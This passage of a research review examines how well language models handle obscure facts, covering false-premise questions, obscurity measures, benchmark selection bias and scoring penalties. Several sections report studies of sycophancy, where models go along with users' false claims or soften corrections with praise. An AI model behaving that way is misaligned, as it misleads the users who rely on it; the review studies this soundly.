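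They traced the problem mainly to fact-checking. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged assumptions one at a time from memory. It rejected 92% of the false assumptions in a set built from Wikidata, but also 26% of the true ones. In a set of questions about cancer, it rejected 93% of the false assumptions and 67% of the true ones.

False assumptions are also less common in practice than in most tests. Wang and colleagues found false assumptions in about 13% of the 100 real user questions they checked, though with such a small sample the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%. At 13%, 130 of every 1,000 questions would contain a false assumption. If the Wikidata rates applied to whole questions, the model would catch 120 of those and wrongly challenge 226 of the other 870.

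Wang and colleagues say that models acting as fact-checkers reject what they can't prove. If so, the models would reject obscure false assumptions only for lack of proof, and would make mistakes on obscure true ones for the same reason. When the same models were answering questions instead, they rarely challenged anything, so an obscure false assumption would usually be accepted. Greater obscurity could therefore predict more false acceptance when models answer questions and less when they check facts. An evaluator needs true and false assumptions at every level of obscurity to tell knowledge apart from a habit of rejecting assumptions.

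### Does difficulty carry over from plain questions?

An evaluator who already has a difficulty scale for plain questions could save a lot of work if it also applied to false-premise versions. The closest test on facts is *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* by Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025). They used direct and loaded questions about the positions of four German parties on policies such as border controls. Direct questions asked whether a party was for or against a policy. Loaded questions had the wrong answer built in, for example by asking whether voters had found out that a party was for a policy it opposed.

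Three models answered each question three times. There were two direct questions per position, so a model could get between zero and six direct answers right. GPT-4o's results depended heavily on this number:

- With at most one direct answer right, it went along with the false assumption all three times for 85% of the loaded questions.
- With two or three right, the figure was 41%.
- With four or five right, it was 31%.
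- With all six right, the most common result was to reject the assumption all three times, which happened for 53% of the loaded questions.

GPT-4o accepted false assumptions more often when it found the fact difficult in direct questions, but knowing the fact was far from enough to make it reject the assumption. Mistral 7B did worse. Even when it had answered all six direct questions correctly, its most common result, at 33%, was to accept the assumption all three times. Llama 3 8B answered 51% of the direct questions correctly, close to a coin toss, so we can learn little from grouping its results by whether it knew the fact.

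The link for GPT-4o may also be weaker than it looks. It answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6% when it was no. A tendency to agree could cause both errors on direct questions and acceptance of loaded ones, even if the model knew the fact, so some of the link could reflect that tendency rather than a lack of knowledge. The results also come from 2024 models answering questions in German about party politics, and may not apply to trivia.

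*BrokenMath* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested whether models would accept false premises in mathematical problems. On proof problems, every model accepted false premises substantially more often when it couldn't solve the original version, though models also accepted some in problems they could solve. The comparison is clean, but it relies on each model's own failures, which differ between models and so can't serve as a common scale.

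*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sorted questions into four levels of difficulty and added a user's opinion about the answer. As the questions got easier, models agreed with wrong opinions less often and kept their correct answers more reliably. Even so, a wrong opinion lowered accuracy at all four levels. The result supports difficulty in general as a predictor, but it doesn't separate obscurity from the other things that make a question hard.

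A model's overall ability, as distinct from how difficult it finds a given question, seems to be a poor predictor of whether it will accept a falsehood. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a user suggested a wrong answer to each problem. The three ways of presenting the suggestion cut average performance by 34%, 11% and 7%. Resistance to the suggestion was only weakly related to how well a model did without it. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the top performers but became highly vulnerable when the wrong answer came with a model-written justification.

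Wording can also change whether a model accepts a false claim, even when the claim is equally obscure in each version. Sathyanathan and colleagues put each of about 13,000 claims into five prompts, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. When asked for the article, the strongest version, reasoning models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false claims, depending on the model.

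Their results also show that a model can get better at rejecting false claims at least partly by disagreeing more readily. Thinking before answering raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 55% to 67%, but lowered its accuracy on true claims from 77% to 70%.

Other researchers have looked for predictors in the language of the question. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines the word that carries the assumption, the grammar around it and how probable the scenario is. A probable scenario is easier to believe, but probability differs from obscurity. For example, it is quite probable that a little-known composer was born in Vienna, whether or not it's true.

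### Statements that conflict with training

The fairest tests of counts have used prompts that state a falsehood outright. In an early example, *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) put sentences such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before questions and measured how much the answer depended on the sentence. They tested Pythia models, which have public training text, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters. For each of 122 kinds of question, they used 50 real names, 50 invented ones and 600 sentences.

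They called their measure the susceptibility score:

susceptibility = H(*A*) − H(*A* | *C*)

*A* is the answer, *C* is the sentence that comes first, and H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is. The score is how much that uncertainty falls once we know which sentence the model read, so a score of 0 means that the sentence makes no difference. For example, if there are two possible sentences and the model answers "Ljubljana" 90% of the time after one and 80% after the other, the score is about 0.01. If the 80% drops to 10%, the score rises to about 0.37.

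For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, real names had significantly lower scores than invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds of open question, and in 61 of 122 for yes-or-no questions. This modestly supports the idea that familiar facts are harder to dislodge. But it compares names the model may have read about with names it had never seen, and distinguishing those is much easier than ranking real facts.

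Du and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared within 50 words of its correct answer in the training text. These counts had a rank correlation of −0.23 with susceptibility. Pairs that often appeared together almost never had very high susceptibility scores, while scores for rare pairs ranged from low to high. An entity's degree in a knowledge graph showed a similar pattern. A high count is therefore some evidence that a model will keep its answer, but a low count doesn't mean that it will change it.

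Another limitation is that the score measures how easily an answer moves in any direction, whether the sentence is true or false, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model accepts falsehoods.

#### A test with known training text

Gottesman and colleagues measured false acceptance more directly, using their 1-billion-parameter model trained only on Wikipedia. They used PopQA questions that the model had answered correctly at some point during training. For each question, they chose up to 50 wrong answers that were of the right type and appeared with the subject somewhere in the training text. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome".

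The model adopted the false statement most often when the subject and the correct answer had appeared together in only 1 to 10 training steps, rather than 100 or more. This is the best evidence that co-occurrence counts predict acceptance of falsehoods, because the counts came from the model's own training text.

The frequency of the false pair mattered too. The model adopted "Rome" more readily if France and Rome had rarely appeared together. This may be because a model trained on many texts that mention both places has learned how they are connected, and that Rome isn't France's capital.

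This counts against the lead, the measure that compares the true pair's count with its strongest rival's, because the lead treats a frequent rival as a source of error. The lead is 0 whether the true and false pairs each appear in 5 passages or in 500, but the experiment suggests that the model would accept the falsehood much more often when they each appear in 5. Someone predicting acceptance of stated falsehoods should therefore keep the two counts separate.

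The amount of training also affected how often the model accepted false statements. At the earliest point tested, it accepted between 58% and 78% of them, depending on the frequency of the two pairs. After about one pass through Wikipedia, it had become much more resistant to false statements about facts with strong associations. The finished model accepted false statements more often when its answers about the fact had switched more between right and wrong during training. Such switching could be a useful sign of shaky knowledge, but few developers publish enough saved versions of a model for outsiders to measure it.

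These findings may not hold for current chatbots. The small model was only completing text, and copying the previous sentence is often a good way to do that. Adopting a statement from the prompt can also be right, for instance when a user mentions that a company has a new director. Neither study compared the counts with page views, IRT difficulty or ratings on the same statements.

### Judging a claim

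When a user asks whether a claim is true, the question doesn't presuppose an answer. The model's verdict can still depend on the rest of the prompt, even though this kind of question seems the easiest of the three cases.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) asked 21 open models whether statements were true, false or neither. They then repeated the question with 100 other statements placed before it, and checked whether each model still accepted the true statements it had accepted before. Some added statements were about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, and others came from well-known fiction, such as the city of Bikini Bottom.

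After reading about invented cities, the typical model stopped accepting 51% to 53% of true statements about where cities are. After reading about fictional cities, it stopped accepting 17% to 27%. For word definitions, the ranges were 49% to 67% and 29% to 34%, respectively.

Dies and colleagues varied the familiarity of the added statements, not of the facts that the models were judging, so this result doesn't prove that models are less likely to stop accepting familiar facts. Their evidence on that question is indirect. When they used a language model to look for themes among the truths that models stopped accepting, rare or obscure concepts came up for 15 of the 21 models. Examples include ptomaine, an old word for a product of decay. Ambiguous names and technical terms also came up. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and a model that stops accepting a truth hasn't necessarily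 accepted a falsehood, since it could have answered "neither".

In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured five open models' acceptance of nine false claims about wind energy, with and without unrelated passages about everyday activities. The passages raised acceptance of false claims in all five models. Averaged over the models, acceptance rose by about 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the claim.

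The passages raised acceptance of false claims by 14 points more than acceptance of true ones, so the models didn't simply become more agreeable. However, they already accepted about 89% of the true claims, which left less room for a rise. The larger problem for an item scale is that the effect was uneven across claims. If the same passage raises acceptance of one claim by 4 points and another by 27, it could change which of them looks harder to reject. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how obscure the claims were, and nine claims would provide little data for a correlation.

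### Popular misconceptions

Models sometimes accept falsehoods even when the truth isn't obscure, and popular misconceptions are the main example. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on questions that many people answer wrongly because of a false belief. In the original results, the largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they were better at learning what people write, including their mistakes.

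A co-occurrence count handles these cases badly. It would rate a question about the left and right halves of the brain as very easy, because a huge amount of text discusses them. But some of that text repeats the myth that people are either "left-brained" or "right-brained", and some refutes it. A count of passages that mention both the subject and the answer includes both kinds, so it would also have to record whether each passage asserts or denies the claim.

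More recent results are better for models than those from TruthfulQA. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) used statements from a well-known book about 50 myths of popular psychology and found that people were more likely than models to believe them. Human error rates are a natural candidate for predicting which myths models accept, since people believe these myths, but they will overstate the difficulty of many statements if models now reject most of the myths.

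In *On Fact and Frequency*, Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) come close to testing the frequency of the falsehood itself. They took false claims about the climate that a model had correctly judged false and reworded them to sound uncertain, for example by adding "may" or "it is believed". In about 25% of cases, the models no longer called the claim false.

The researchers also asked the models to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how often people make statements like these. The higher a model's estimate, the more likely it was to stop calling the claim false. Starting from a 25% chance, an estimate 10 points higher corresponds to a chance of about 40% for GPT-4o mini and 30% for Llama 3 8B. For Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2, the estimates explained very little of the variation.

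This is weak evidence that models accept common falsehoods more readily, because the frequencies are the models' own estimates, not counts from any text. The wording of the claims could also produce the correlation. Phrases like "it is believed" changed the verdict about half the time, and van de Sande and colleagues note that "some people believe the earth is flat" is true. If models also give claims with such phrases high frequency estimates, the correlation could appear even if frequency had no effect on acceptance.

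At least for well-known myths, a model could accept a falsehood because the truth is rarely stated or because the falsehood is often repeated. A single scale from famous to obscure would put these two cases at opposite ends.

### Models that recognise a falsehood but don't say so

A model may go along with a false claim for reasons other than ignorance. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put false statements from a multilingual version of MMLU into two kinds of prompt. One asked directly whether the statement was true. In the other, a student or professor mentioned the statement while asking for search terms, study resources or academic papers.

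Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in five languages. When users asked for resources or papers, the models challenged the user's statement in only 65.3% of their responses. Most models did so less often than when they had to verify the same statements, though the gap was small for the two Qwen 3.5 models. Models also challenged a statement less when the user said it came from a textbook rather than a friend.

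The statements are the same in both kinds of prompt, so their obscurity can't explain the gap. Obscurity could still affect which statements a model accepts, for example if it is confident enough to correct a user about the boiling point of water but not about a minor treaty. The study didn't test this.

It also found that a yes-or-no record of acceptance can overstate a model's performance, because a response that counts as a rejection can still leave the reader misinformed. About 29% of the responses to requests for resources or papers mixed pushback with praise or agreement. In an experiment with 300 people, participants rated the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a response. English speakers rated the statement as inaccurate only 47% of the time even after responses that clearly refuted it, and 29% of the time after indirect pushback.

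The gap depends partly on what prompts a model to check a statement. When the researchers made responses begin with "Wait a minute", the models challenged more of the false statements. In English, some models challenged them as often as when verifying claims directly, although some also challenged more of the true statements. The phrase adds no facts, so the models must already have had much of the relevant knowledge.

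### Measures that remain untested

None of these comparisons includes IRT difficulty or expert ratings. The nearest substitutes are the difficulty levels in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, the model's own failures in *BrokenMath* and the direct answers in Lachenmaier and colleagues' study. All three suggest that IRT difficulty would predict acceptance of falsehoods to some extent, because a given model probably can't spot the error in a question that most models fail. None of them shows how well IRT difficulty would predict it compared with a co-occurrence count.

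A first test could use existing data. The false statements in *Pushback in a Haystack* come from MMLU questions, and Paquin and Jain have already estimated how difficult those questions are. Matching the statements to these estimates would show whether models leave more false statements unchallenged when the original question is hard. Because MMLU covers school and university subjects, the result would be more informative about difficulty in general than about obscure facts.

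A single IRT scale, with one ability for each model, may not work for both plain questions and false statements. In the experiment with probability problems, resistance to a wrong suggestion was only weakly related to ordinary performance. If the same is true here, a model could have high ability on plain questions and low ability on false statements. Evaluators would then need to fit a separate scale to answers about false statements, or give each model a second ability.

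Experts would also need to answer a different question. They usually judge how hard it is to know the right answer, but how believable the wrong answer is may matter more for false acceptance. A question can be hard even when a particular wrong answer is easy to reject. For example, few people know where a minor composer was born, but nobody would believe that he was born on the moon.

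## How does the choice of measure change conclusions about rare facts?

An evaluator can estimate how much worse a model does on rare facts by ranking items with some measure of obscurity and comparing accuracy on the most and least obscure items. A weak measure mixes rare and common facts in both groups, which shrinks the measured gap even though the model is the same.

For example, suppose a model's log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1 for each standard deviation of log exposure. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 0 means 50% and 1 means 73%.) Suppose also that log exposure follows a bell curve, and that the model gets items of average exposure right half the time. The most exposed fifth of the items is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the least exposed fifth is 1.4 below it. The model therefore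 scores 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 80%, on the most exposed fifth and about 20% on the least exposed.

We can also sort the same items by a popularity proxy that correlates with exposure at 0.35, roughly the correlation Zhang, Wang and colleagues found between page views and text frequency. The top fifth on the proxy is only 0.35 × 1.4 = 0.49 standard deviations above average in exposure, so the scores become 62% and 38%.

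| Correlation of the measure with exposure | Top fifth | Bottom fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 0.75 | 74% | 26% | 48 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 34 |
| 0.35 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| 0.2 | 57% | 43% | 14 |

These figures assign every item the mean of its fifth. Averaging over the actual spread within each fifth gives about 79% and 21% for a perfect measure and 60% and 40% for the weak proxy, so the simplification makes little difference.

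A weak proxy also makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose a second model's log-odds rise by only 0.5 per standard deviation. Its true gap is 34 points, compared with 60 for the first model. When facts are sorted by the weak proxy, the gaps shrink to 12 and 24 points, so the difference between the models falls from 26 points to 12. If one evaluator tests a model with a good measure and another tests its successor with a poor one, the successor can seem more reliable on rare facts even when the two models are equally reliable.

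An evaluator who knew the correlation could correct for it. Scores of 62% and 38% are 0.49 above and below zero in log-odds, and dividing by 0.35 recovers 1.4. But for closed models nobody knows the correlation. The calculation also assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to difficulty. If pages with few views also tend to have ambiguous names, the gap could be too wide instead.

### Tiers and tests made from failures

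Sorting questions by whether models failed them produces the opposite bias. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly answering each of 500 questions about common facts and a 20% chance for each of 500 about rare ones. An evaluator runs it once and labels the 500 questions it passes "easy" and the 500 it fails "hard", so the gap between the groups on that run is 100 points by definition. If the model's answers vary at random, a second run would give 68% and 32% on average, because the "easy" group includes 100 rare facts and the "hard" group includes 100 common ones. The true gap between common and rare facts is 60 points, which the first run overstates and the second, with a gap of 36 points, understates.

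*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* sorts questions into tiers based on the failures of six reference models, which exaggerates Gemini's lead on rare facts. Tier 6 contains questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and the five weaker reference models did not. Models in the Gemini 3 family score up to 94% on it, while the best result from any other company's model is 72.2%, by GPT-5.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed every tier 7 question when the tiers were set, so its knowledge seems to stop abruptly between the two tiers. Some of Gemini's lead may be real, but these tiers can't show how much.

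The study leaves Gemini 3 out of its main estimates but keeps the other five reference models in the data that relate scores to model size. Keeping them seems to distort the overall trend little, since it fits almost equally well when each model is left out in turn.

Tests built from questions that particular models failed have the same problem. OpenAI built SimpleQA in 2024 from questions that its GPT-4 models tended to get wrong. Haas and colleagues used the failures of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to guide the selection of questions for its successor, SimpleQA Verified. When, as a final step, they dropped the 73 questions that all three models could answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, even though the remaining facts were no more obscure than before. The drop is about what one would expect if Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered nearly all of the 73 correctly.

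The same cut lowers a weaker model's score more. GPT-4o answered 344 of the final 1,000 questions correctly. If the 73 questions were put back and it answered them all correctly again, it would have 417 out of 1,073, or 39% instead of 34%.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did significantly worse on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to select the questions, and the two Claude models are successors of another. o4-mini, which wasn't used in the selection, did significantly better. This pattern is consistent with selection bias but doesn't prove it, because Haas and colleagues also corrected answers and changed the mix of topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor of the third model used in the selection, did only slightly worse.

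*The FACTS Leaderboard* tries to avoid the bias in its 2,104-question closed-book part by keeping only questions that five open-weight models all failed, so that no commercial model on the leaderboard took part in the selection. This is fairer to the models it ranks, though the five open models and their close relatives could not be added on equal terms. Selecting questions this way doesn't make them a sample of rare facts. For example, one question asks who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Its inclusion shows that all five models got it wrong, but doesn't show how many pages mention the answer.

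Updating a test can change what its scores mean. For example, comparing a model's scores from before and after the October 2026 revision of AA-Omniscience doesn't show whether the model has learned more rare facts. An evaluator who has to build difficulty tiers from models' failures could split the reference models into two groups, use one group to set the tiers and report results only for the other, then repeat the process with the groups swapped.

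### Does scale fix the long tail?

Gottesman and colleagues compared models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters. They found that size helped mainly with facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages. They controlled the training text and counted the passages, so this is clean evidence that, at these sizes, adding parameters mostly helps with common facts.

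More training text may have helped where more parameters didn't. OLMo-2-1B, a model of about the same size trained on far more data, answered 13.9% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 7.4% for the best of Gottesman and colleagues' models. The scores were much closer, 74% and 66%, on questions whose subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia. Most of the difference therefore came from facts that are rare in Wikipedia. But those facts may not have been rare in OLMo 2's training data, so the comparison doesn't show that OLMo 2 learns better from a few mentions.

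*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* covers a much wider range of model sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a tenfold increase in size added across 93 open models.

| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 7 | 14 | 28 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 2 |

Scale helped most in the middle tiers, which include many facts that a 1-billion-parameter model has no hope of recalling. This needn't contradict the results from the small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes accuracy in each tier as an S-shaped curve, which is flat for models that are too small, steep over some range of sizes and flat again near the top. Here is an invented group of facts with such a curve:

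| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

A researcher would find that model size barely matters for these facts when testing models between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, but that it matters a great deal between 1 and 100 billion. The small gain in tier 6 could likewise mean that most open models are still too small to be on the steep part of the curve.

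However, the gains by tier are partly circular. A tier 5 question is one that the reference model with 235 billion parameters failed and the one with 1 trillion answered, so accuracy on tier 5 rises between those sizes by definition. Showing that rare facts in particular need large models would require tiers based on a measure that doesn't come from the models.

Harder questions tend to be about more obscure researchers. Among the 345 questions about computer scientists, the median researcher has 6,859 citations in tier 3 and 325 in tier 7. The number of citations had a rank correlation of 0.575 with the share of models that recognised the researcher. But citations and a related publication measure together explained only about 35% of the variation. Models recognised researchers whose names are attached to widely used software more often than their citations would suggest, and researchers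 with common names less often. Obscurity is therefore one of several reasons models fail the questions in tier 7.

A model's size also appears to matter more than its release date. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, scores at a given size on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) tested an earlier version of the study in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found no improvement over time under any set of assumptions they tried. The lack of improvement applies to the scale as a whole, though, not the rarest facts alone.

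The scoring rule can change the conclusion as much as the choice of questions can. Pan and colleagues tested the Qwen3.5 family on their questions with more than one verified answer. The middle column counts responses that gave at least one verified answer and no wrong one, and the last column counts those that gave all the verified answers and no wrong one.

| Parameters | At least one answer | All answers |
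|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 19% | 2% |
| 9 billion | 59% | 12% |
| 27 billion | 75% | 19% |
| 122 billion | 85% | 28% |
| 397 billion | 92% | 32% |

A tenfold increase in model size added about 32 points on average under the more lenient rule, but only 13 under the stricter one. The largest model answered nearly all the questions correctly under the lenient rule and still failed two out of three under the stricter one.

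I don't think the lenient result proves that scale has nearly solved the problem of rare facts. Pan and colleagues found their facts in web pages that a quality filter had rejected, but a badly written page can contain a well-known fact, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, which is one of their examples. They also required authoritative sources for every answer, which must have removed many of the least documented facts. Counting the passages for each question would show how much of the improvement came from facts that are actually rare.

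### Are rare facts missing or hard to recall?

Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately, grading more than 4 million responses from 13 models. The leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking.

Like Gemini-3-Pro, other leading models typically showed a small gap between popular and rare facts in storage and a much larger one in recall, often more than 25 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem with rare facts has shifted from learning them to recalling them. If that is right, developers may gain more from improving the later stages of training, or from letting models think, than from building larger models.

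Part of the contrast may come from how the study defines storing and knowing a fact. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes at least one of two tests that supply the original passage up to the answer. It counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four ordinary questions about it, two in the order of the source and two reversed. A model passes a test or question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct.

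In the invented example below, all six tests are equally hard and their results are independent. The model has a 97% chance of passing any one test about a popular fact and a 90% chance of passing one about a rare fact.

| Result | Popular | Rare | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a given test | 97% | 90% | 7 |
| Stored (passes at least one of two) | 99.9% | 99% | 1 |
| Known (passes all four) | 89% | 66% | 23 |

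A modest difference on single questions almost disappears when measuring storage and becomes very large when measuring recall, even though nothing in the example makes recall harder than storage. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the definitions probably account for less of the gap than they do in the example, but they could still account for much of it.

Other results suggest that the distinction between facts a model hasn't stored and facts it can't recall is more than a matter of definition. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. We would expect this gap if thinking helps a model recall facts it has stored, but some of the gap would also appear if the stored facts were simply easier. A more direct check would compare one storage test with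 one ordinary question, separately for popular and rare facts.

The result also depends on which facts count as rare. Calderon and colleagues define rarity by page views, which are a weak guide to how often a fact appeared in the training text, so some of the "rare" facts may have been common there. This would shrink the gaps for both storage and recall, so it can't explain why one gap is larger than the other. The researchers also discarded a fact if a model with access to search found several possible answers to any of its questions, or needed clarification. Question writing and filtering removed more than half of the 5,000 candidates, and poorly documented facts were probably among the most likely to be removed.

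For small models, missing facts are the larger problem. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. As the models grew, a larger share of their errors came from failing to recall facts they had stored.

The hardest questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, those in tier 7, may also concern facts that even leading models haven't stored. The best models answer about 22–28% of them. Thinking raised the overall score in 18 of 30 pairs of otherwise matching models, and the average gain across all 30 pairs was 2.3 points. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7. If thinking mainly helps models recall stored facts, this suggests that they have stored few of the facts in tier 7.

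This evidence is indirect, since thinking also made some models decline to answer more often, but it offers a way to reconcile the two studies. Leading models seem to have stored most of what is on Wikipedia, including much that few people read, but probably not the research field of someone with 20 citations. Evaluators will therefore tend to find a recall problem if they define "rare" by Wikipedia page views, and missing knowledge if they define it by the failures of leading models.

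### Is a cautious model less knowledgeable?

Even a small penalty for each false answer can reverse the order in which accuracy ranks two models. If model A has more correct answers than model B but also more false ones, they tie when:

penalty = (correct answers of A − correct answers of B) / (false answers of A − false answers of B)

The table applies this to three pairs of models, the first two from *The FACTS Leaderboard* and the third from SimpleQA Verified. For the first two pairs, I counted a response as false if the model neither answered correctly nor declined to answer.

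| Model A and model B | Correct | False | Penalty at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 | 57.0% and 55.7% | 41.1% and 31.0% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini | 30.6% and 16.0% | 64.3% and 16.4% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4 | 32.7% and 19.2% | 63.7% and 16.3% | 0.28 |

Model A is more accurate in all three comparisons, but Model B scores higher in all three if each false answer subtracts a full point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score.

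The penalty for false answers also determines when a model should guess. If a model has a chance *p* of being right and loses λ points for a false answer, its expected score is *p* − λ(1 − *p*) if it answers and 0 if it declines. It should therefore answer only if *p* is above λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 20% for a penalty of 0.25, and zero when there is no penalty. A model trained to answer only when it is more likely right than wrong will therefore score lower on accuracy than if it always guessed, even though it knows just as much.

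Some tests instead report accuracy on only the questions a model attempts. GPT-5 mini, which declined 67.6% of the questions on the closed-book part of the FACTS leaderboard, ranked 14th of 15 models by accuracy on all questions but 7th by accuracy on attempted ones, with 49.6% correct. Accuracy on attempted questions isn't a fair measure of knowledge either, because it excludes the questions a model declines. A model that answers little besides easy questions, such as the capitals of large countries, can get a nearly perfect score.

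Refusals affect scores most on rare facts because cautious models refuse those questions most often. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% overall and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The newer model's much higher refusal rate on the obscure questions is an obvious explanation. The paper argues that refusals account for most of the gap if Sonnet 4 has at least as much factual knowledge as its predecessor, but notes that knowledge hidden by refusals can't be measured directly.

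Apart from lucky guesses, the share of questions a model answers correctly is a lower limit on the share it knows, and adding the share it declines gives an upper limit. If a model declines 85% of the questions in a tier, these limits are 85 percentage points apart, and we can infer almost nothing about its knowledge from its accuracy there. Asking the questions again and telling the model to give its best guess would narrow the range, but more of the extra correct answers would be lucky guesses.

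The wording of the questions may add to the problem. Questions about computer scientists, which are concentrated in the harder tiers, ask the model to say so if it doesn't know the person, while the study's other example questions do not. Some of the rise in refusals from the easy tiers to the hard ones could therefore come from this request rather than from the obscurity of the subjects.

#### How penalties reorder models

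*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates each model's size from its score, by finding how large an open model would need to be to get the same score. The estimates below, in trillions of parameters, come from the same answers scored with different penalties.

| Penalty for a false answer | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
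| 0.25 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4.1 seems to be about four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7. With a penalty of 1 they are equal, and with a penalty of 2 Opus 4.7 is ahead. In the three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 almost never declined to answer when it didn't know, so each increase in the penalty lowers its score.

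The choice of measure also affects apparent trends. With no penalty, the scores of Claude Opus fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 67.6% for 4.7 and 61.9% for 4.8. Taken literally, the size estimates would mean Anthropic cut the model's size by about four fifths in two releases. The study attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, and most of the decline disappears with a mild penalty.

The first version of the study used a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and set negative tier scores to zero, although the text said otherwise. This rule helps models that guess, since a model that gets 5% of a hard tier right and 80% wrong scores 0 instead of −75. Small models gained most, which changed the relationship between score and size and inflated the estimates for the largest commercial models. The rule also led the first version to report that every model was near zero in tier 7, where the typical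 model gets about 8% without a penalty.

Sturb and LawrenceC removed the rule and excluded 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters, compared with nearly 10 trillion in the original. They take the lower number as a sign of how unreliable the estimates are, not as the model's true size.

Bojie Li, who wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, replied with estimates for 12 combinations of scoring rules and open models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li accepted that a range would have been more honest than a single number. The revised paper has no penalty and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range reflects differences between models of the same size but not the choice of scoring rule.

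Removing the penalty makes the score simpler and leaves less room to tune it. But it also favours models that guess, so the score can understate how much a cautious model knows.

### What an evaluation should report

Badhe and colleagues note that differences in terminology, tests and procedures already make findings about the long tail hard to compare. Most of the disagreements above would be easier to resolve if each evaluation stated a few choices that cost little to write down:

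- **The measure.** "Rare" could mean few page views, few passages that mention both the subject and the answer, or many failures by other models. The report should name the measure and say whether it applies to the subject, the answer or the pair.
- **The corpus and dates.** A count needs the name and version of the corpus, the unit counted and the method for finding names. Page views need a language and a period.
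- **The reference models.** If failures helped to select or sort the items, the report should list the models involved and mark the results of those models and their relatives.
- **The thresholds.** Cut-offs such as "1 to 10 passages" are more useful than "tail", and the report should include the number of items in each group.
- **The answers.** Correct answers, false answers and refusals should appear separately for each group, along with any penalty and the exact instruction about declining.
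- **A second measure.** The same answers, sorted another way, show whether the conclusion depends on the first measure.

Such a report could be quite short. In this invented example, the evaluator sorts the same 2,000 items by co-occurrence count and then by page views:

| Group | Items | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more shared passages | 400 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 1 to 10 shared passages | 400 | 41% | 24% | 35% |
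| Most-viewed fifth of subjects | 400 | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Least-viewed fifth of subjects | 400 | 55% | 20% | 25% |

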